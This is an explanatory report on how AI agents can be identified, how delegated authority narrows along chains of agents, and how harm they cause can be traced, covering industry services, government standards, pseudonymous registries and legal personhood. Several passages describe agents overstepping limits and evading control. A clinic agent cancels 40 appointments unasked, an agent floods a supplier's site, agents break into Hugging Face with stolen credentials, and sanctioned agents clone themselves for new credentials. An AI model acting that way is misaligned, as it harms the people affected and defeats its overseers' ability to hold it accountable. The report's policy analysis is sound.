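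When the clinic's agent canceled 40 appointments, an identifier could have shown which agent did it. The clinic would also need a record of permissions to find out whether the receptionist had authorized the cancellations. Neither would show who had the duty to make the agent ask before canceling so many. A law, a contract or the clinic's own rules would have to assign that duty.

### How authority narrows along a chain

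A delegated credential is a signed digital record in which one party allows another to do certain things on its behalf. One example is the payment mandate that some shopping agents carry.

Suppose the clinic's office manager may spend up to $5,000 on supplies. On Monday the manager lets agent A search for supplies and spend up to $300 until Friday. A then asks agent B, from another company, to help, and lets it search only. B may do only what every grant in the chain allows:

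B's authority = (manager's own powers) ∩ (manager's grant to A) ∩ (A's grant to B)

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between the grants.

| | Search | Spending limit | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's own powers | Yes | $5,000 | No set date |
| Manager's grant to A | Yes | $300 | Friday |
| A's grant to B | Yes | None allowed | No date stated |
| What B may actually do | Yes | None allowed | Friday |

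The lowest limit and the earliest date always apply. If A mistakenly allowed B to spend $1,000, B's limit would still be $300, because A can't pass on authority it doesn't have. IMDA applies the same principle to people, who should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

But the overlap doesn't limit their total spending. If A also let B spend up to $300, the clinic could lose $600 even if each agent stayed within its limit. To prevent this, both agents have to draw on one shared balance.

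*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes a system that works out what an agent may access each time it makes a request. In the paper's example, an employee named Bob can read an engineering folder and authorizes an agent to act for him for one hour. The agent can open the folder only if an unbroken chain of grants leads back to someone who may read it, and only while the agent has an active session in the engineering department. When the hour ends or somebody removes the session, the agent loses access, even though Bob still has it. A grant can also limit how many times agents may pass it on. If the limit is zero, the agent that receives the grant can't pass it to another agent.

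Expiry is the simpler way to end authority, because nobody has to act. When Friday passes, both A and B lose their permissions. If the manager instead revokes A's grant on Wednesday, B's authority should end too, since it came through A.

Whether B stops depends on how the supplier's website checks its permission. Many existing systems issue a token, a digital pass whose contents stay the same until it expires. If B has a token that is valid until Friday, and the website checks only the signature and the date, B can keep searching for two days after the manager withdraws permission. The website could check with the clinic's system every time that the permission is still valid, but then all the agents' work would stop if that system failed. A common compromise is to issue tokens that last only a few minutes, so that a revoked agent can't continue for long.

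Ibrahim and Li assume a central system that all the agents can reach and trust. This assumption is reasonable within one company but much less so when B belongs to a supplier the clinic has never heard of. IMDA acknowledges that current systems have trouble with agents that create subagents or that work for several people with different permissions.

### What the record proves when B causes harm

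Suppose B looks for cheap gloves by sending 50,000 searches in an hour to a small supplier's website. The website crashes, and the supplier loses a day's orders. B only searched, which its grant allowed.

If the agents signed every step, the records show that the requests came from somebody with B's secret key, that A let B search and that the manager authorized A. The supplier can therefore find the clinic and ask it to stop B. Without those records, the supplier might only have been able to block an internet address, and B could have returned from another.

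The records don't establish who was at fault for the crash, because a signed chain of permissions doesn't show who had a duty to prevent it. Four parties had some ability to do so. The manager could have limited the number of searches but probably never thought of it. A's developer could have made A add such a limit whenever it delegates a search, and B's developer could have made B slow down when the website was overloaded. The supplier could have restricted the traffic.

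The grant is also a poor defense against the supplier. It shows that B stayed within the limits the clinic and its agents had set, but the supplier never agreed to those limits, and the clinic had no right to authorize damage to someone else's business.

Even the link to B is uncertain, because a thief could have used B's key. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) describe how an owner could also register an agent, build up a good reputation for it and then secretly replace its model. They propose comparing the agent's behavior over time with that of the model its owner declared. This might catch a crude swap, but it could also flag an honest update. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on IDs could lead to false accusations against users who lack the expertise to show that the ID system failed. They recommend that investigators also look for other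 evidence.

### What companies already use

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs every web request it sends, and Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, lets sites verify signed requests using published keys. A website can therefore confirm that a request came from a particular company's agent. The signature alone doesn't identify the customer who sent the agent or show what that customer allowed it to do.

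Google Cloud, Alibaba Cloud and Microsoft offer services that give each of a customer's agents its own identity. Google ties the credentials to the environment in which the agent runs, so a thief can't use them elsewhere. In September, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reported that Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform combines controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, supports credentials that limit what an agent may do for a user.

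Most of these services help a company keep track of its own agents. They would show the clinic which of its agents had contacted the glove supplier. The supplier would benefit only if the clinic or its software firm shared that information.

### What governments have published or planned

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in 2026 and was still working out the principles in the autumn. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) made NIST's case in August that agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October with principles for building one. Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said in August that the US government had no unified way to establish the identity of its own agents across agencies (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital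 IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

China has gone further, at least on paper. In June, its market regulator released seven standards for connecting agents, including rules for identity codes and a unified system to manage them, according to Cao (2026) in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*. The standards are guidance and not mandatory, according to 新浪网's *给“AI”发身份证，国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026).

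A separate guide from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, calls for a central registration platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. In November, 20 organizations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a voluntary convention that promises ways to verify agents, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

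Singapore's rule on identity is also voluntary, but it is the most direct about accountability. IMDA wants each agent's identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. It also wants the organization to issue all identities from one central system, so that it can spot unusual ones and remove those it no longer needs. The organization should also record whether an agent was acting independently or for a particular person. One weakness is that a supervising agent can't be held responsible, so it must itself be linked, directly or through other agents, to a person or a department.

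### Copies, false owners and agents without IDs

Agents are much harder to register than people or cars because somebody can copy an agent a thousand times, run the copies for a second and delete them. Ramil and colleagues argue that a central registrar works poorly for such agents because it relies on each one having a single, lasting address. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), writing in the online publication AI Frontiers, want a system that works whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, and that tracks its ancestry when someone copies it or merges it with another.

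This would be a serious problem if every copy needed its own registration, but a short-lived copy could instead carry a credential from a registered parent, much as B carries one from A. The glove supplier needs to find the organization behind the searches and doesn't need to know which of ten copies sent them. An investigator might, but could find out from the organization's logs. People can also break the link between a copy and its parent. Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes the contents of one conversation into a new one.

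False owners are harder to deal with. Ramil and colleagues propose deriving each agent's identifier from a cryptographic key instead of getting it from a registrar. Because no office has to approve the identifier, one person can create thousands of agents that look independent, perhaps to manipulate a market or fill the clinic's calendar. They would therefore also require a signed, time-limited delegation from a responsible human.

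The signature makes it harder for the owner to deny having authorized the agent, but it doesn't prove that the owner gave a real name. An owner could use a stolen identity, a borrowed one or a shell company. Registries could check identity documents and demand a deposit, which would make fraud more expensive but also burden honest people who have little money.

Agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download, may have no company behind them to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service for people who want one, similar to Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. Where people don't want an ID, they suggest that a bank could require a digital signature before an agent uses its services, and that cloud companies could investigate unusually large uses of computing power.

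These checks work only when an agent needs something from an organization that runs them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face got in through security flaws and stolen credentials, so asking for an agent ID at the login page would not have stopped them. Requiring IDs would mainly let services limit unidentified agents' access. That could have prevented the 30 false bookings at the clinic, but it wouldn't help trace a skilled attacker.

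### Surveillance and a design that hides names

An identifier that makes agents traceable can make their users traceable too. Suppose a patient's personal agent shows the same identifier to an anonymous forum on depression and to a job site. If the two compared records, they could connect the patient's questions about medication to a named job applicant. Chan and colleagues compare this to the cookies that track people across websites. They also worry that governments could force companies to reveal who was using an agent, and that services could rank users and unfairly turn some away. Chan adds that services might admit only agents from approved companies, which could lock people into agents that don't serve their interests.

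Hadfield and colleagues describe a design meant to avoid much of this. It came out of an August 2026 workshop with 25 leaders from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. An independent registry records the person or company responsible for each agent and issues "pairwise pseudonymous identifiers". "Pairwise" means that each organization sees a different identifier for the same agent, so the forum and the job site couldn't use the identifiers to match their records. Like a license plate, an identifier reveals little by itself, but the registry can trace it to the responsible party.

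The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, including the models it uses, the tests it has undergone, whom it acts for and what it may do. Other parties would choose how much of this to check. The clinic might check nothing when an agent asks about opening hours, confirm that the agent is registered before letting it book, and demand proof of the patient's permission before releasing test results. A neutral third party could store the most sensitive information and disclose it only through a legal process after the agent caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues think companies could begin building this with existing and proposed standards, without a new law.

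The design makes it harder for businesses to build profiles of people, but someone still has to keep a list of who owns which agent. Hackers could steal that list, and a promise of due process offers little protection in a country whose courts don't restrain the government. A clinic also needs a patient's real name, so it could still match its records with a pharmacy's, whatever identifier the agent used. One way to reduce the risk is to require full registration only for agents that businesses and governments run, since those affect the most people. A private person's agent could carry a simpler label, with the owner's name available only by court order.

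When checks are optional, the clinic might not store an agent's identifier because the booking looked routine. The registry will then have nothing to trace if the booking turns out to be false. Services should therefore keep the identifier for a limited time even when they don't look it up.

### Agents whose owner is dead or missing

An agent could earn enough money to pay for its own servers and keep running for years after its owner died. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) ask who would be responsible if such an agent harmed somebody. They consider requiring every agent to have a person or company as its owner or guardian, but that rule fails in these cases because there is nobody left to sue.

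Leibo and colleagues draw on maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner is in another country or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims. This doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues likewise treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can split up for practical purposes. For example, an agent might be able to make contracts and be sued without having the right to vote.

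This proposal would require certain agents to register as legal persons and could require them to hold capital or insurance. After a harm, a court could seize the money or cancel the registration, and other businesses would then refuse to deal with the agent. The seized money could compensate a victim even if the agent was indifferent to losing it.

Unlike a ship, an agent can copy itself, which weakens the comparison. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent under sanctions might clone itself and obtain new credentials, like a company that closes to escape its debts and reopens under another name. They propose making new identities harder to get, for example by requiring a substantial deposit or a supervisor who accepts a duty to monitor the agent.

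Registration also has to happen while somebody is willing to do it. An owner who wants to hide an agent won't register it, so the proposal works best for agents that had a known owner and lost one. Those agents may have simpler solutions. Property normally passes to somebody when its owner dies, and a bank could freeze an agent's account unless a living person or an active company renewed the agent's authority each year. A freeze would not stop an agent that kept its money in cryptocurrency, which Hadfield and colleagues consider particularly dangerous because it has no identity checks and nobody can reverse the payments.

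Some politicians are considering a form of personhood for agents that have owners. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a type of company that people would own but only AI agents would run, and a similar proposal appeared in Delaware in July 2026. Hadfield and colleagues see possible benefits, since businesses may be more willing to deal with an agent they can sue. But they doubt that personhood is necessary for accountability, because existing law can already reach the people and companies behind agents, and they warn that owners could use it to escape liability. For example, a company could move a risky agent into a separate legal person with $10,000 in capital. If the agent then caused $200,000 of damage and the victims could sue only the agent, they would be $190,000 short, while the company that profited from the agent kept its money.
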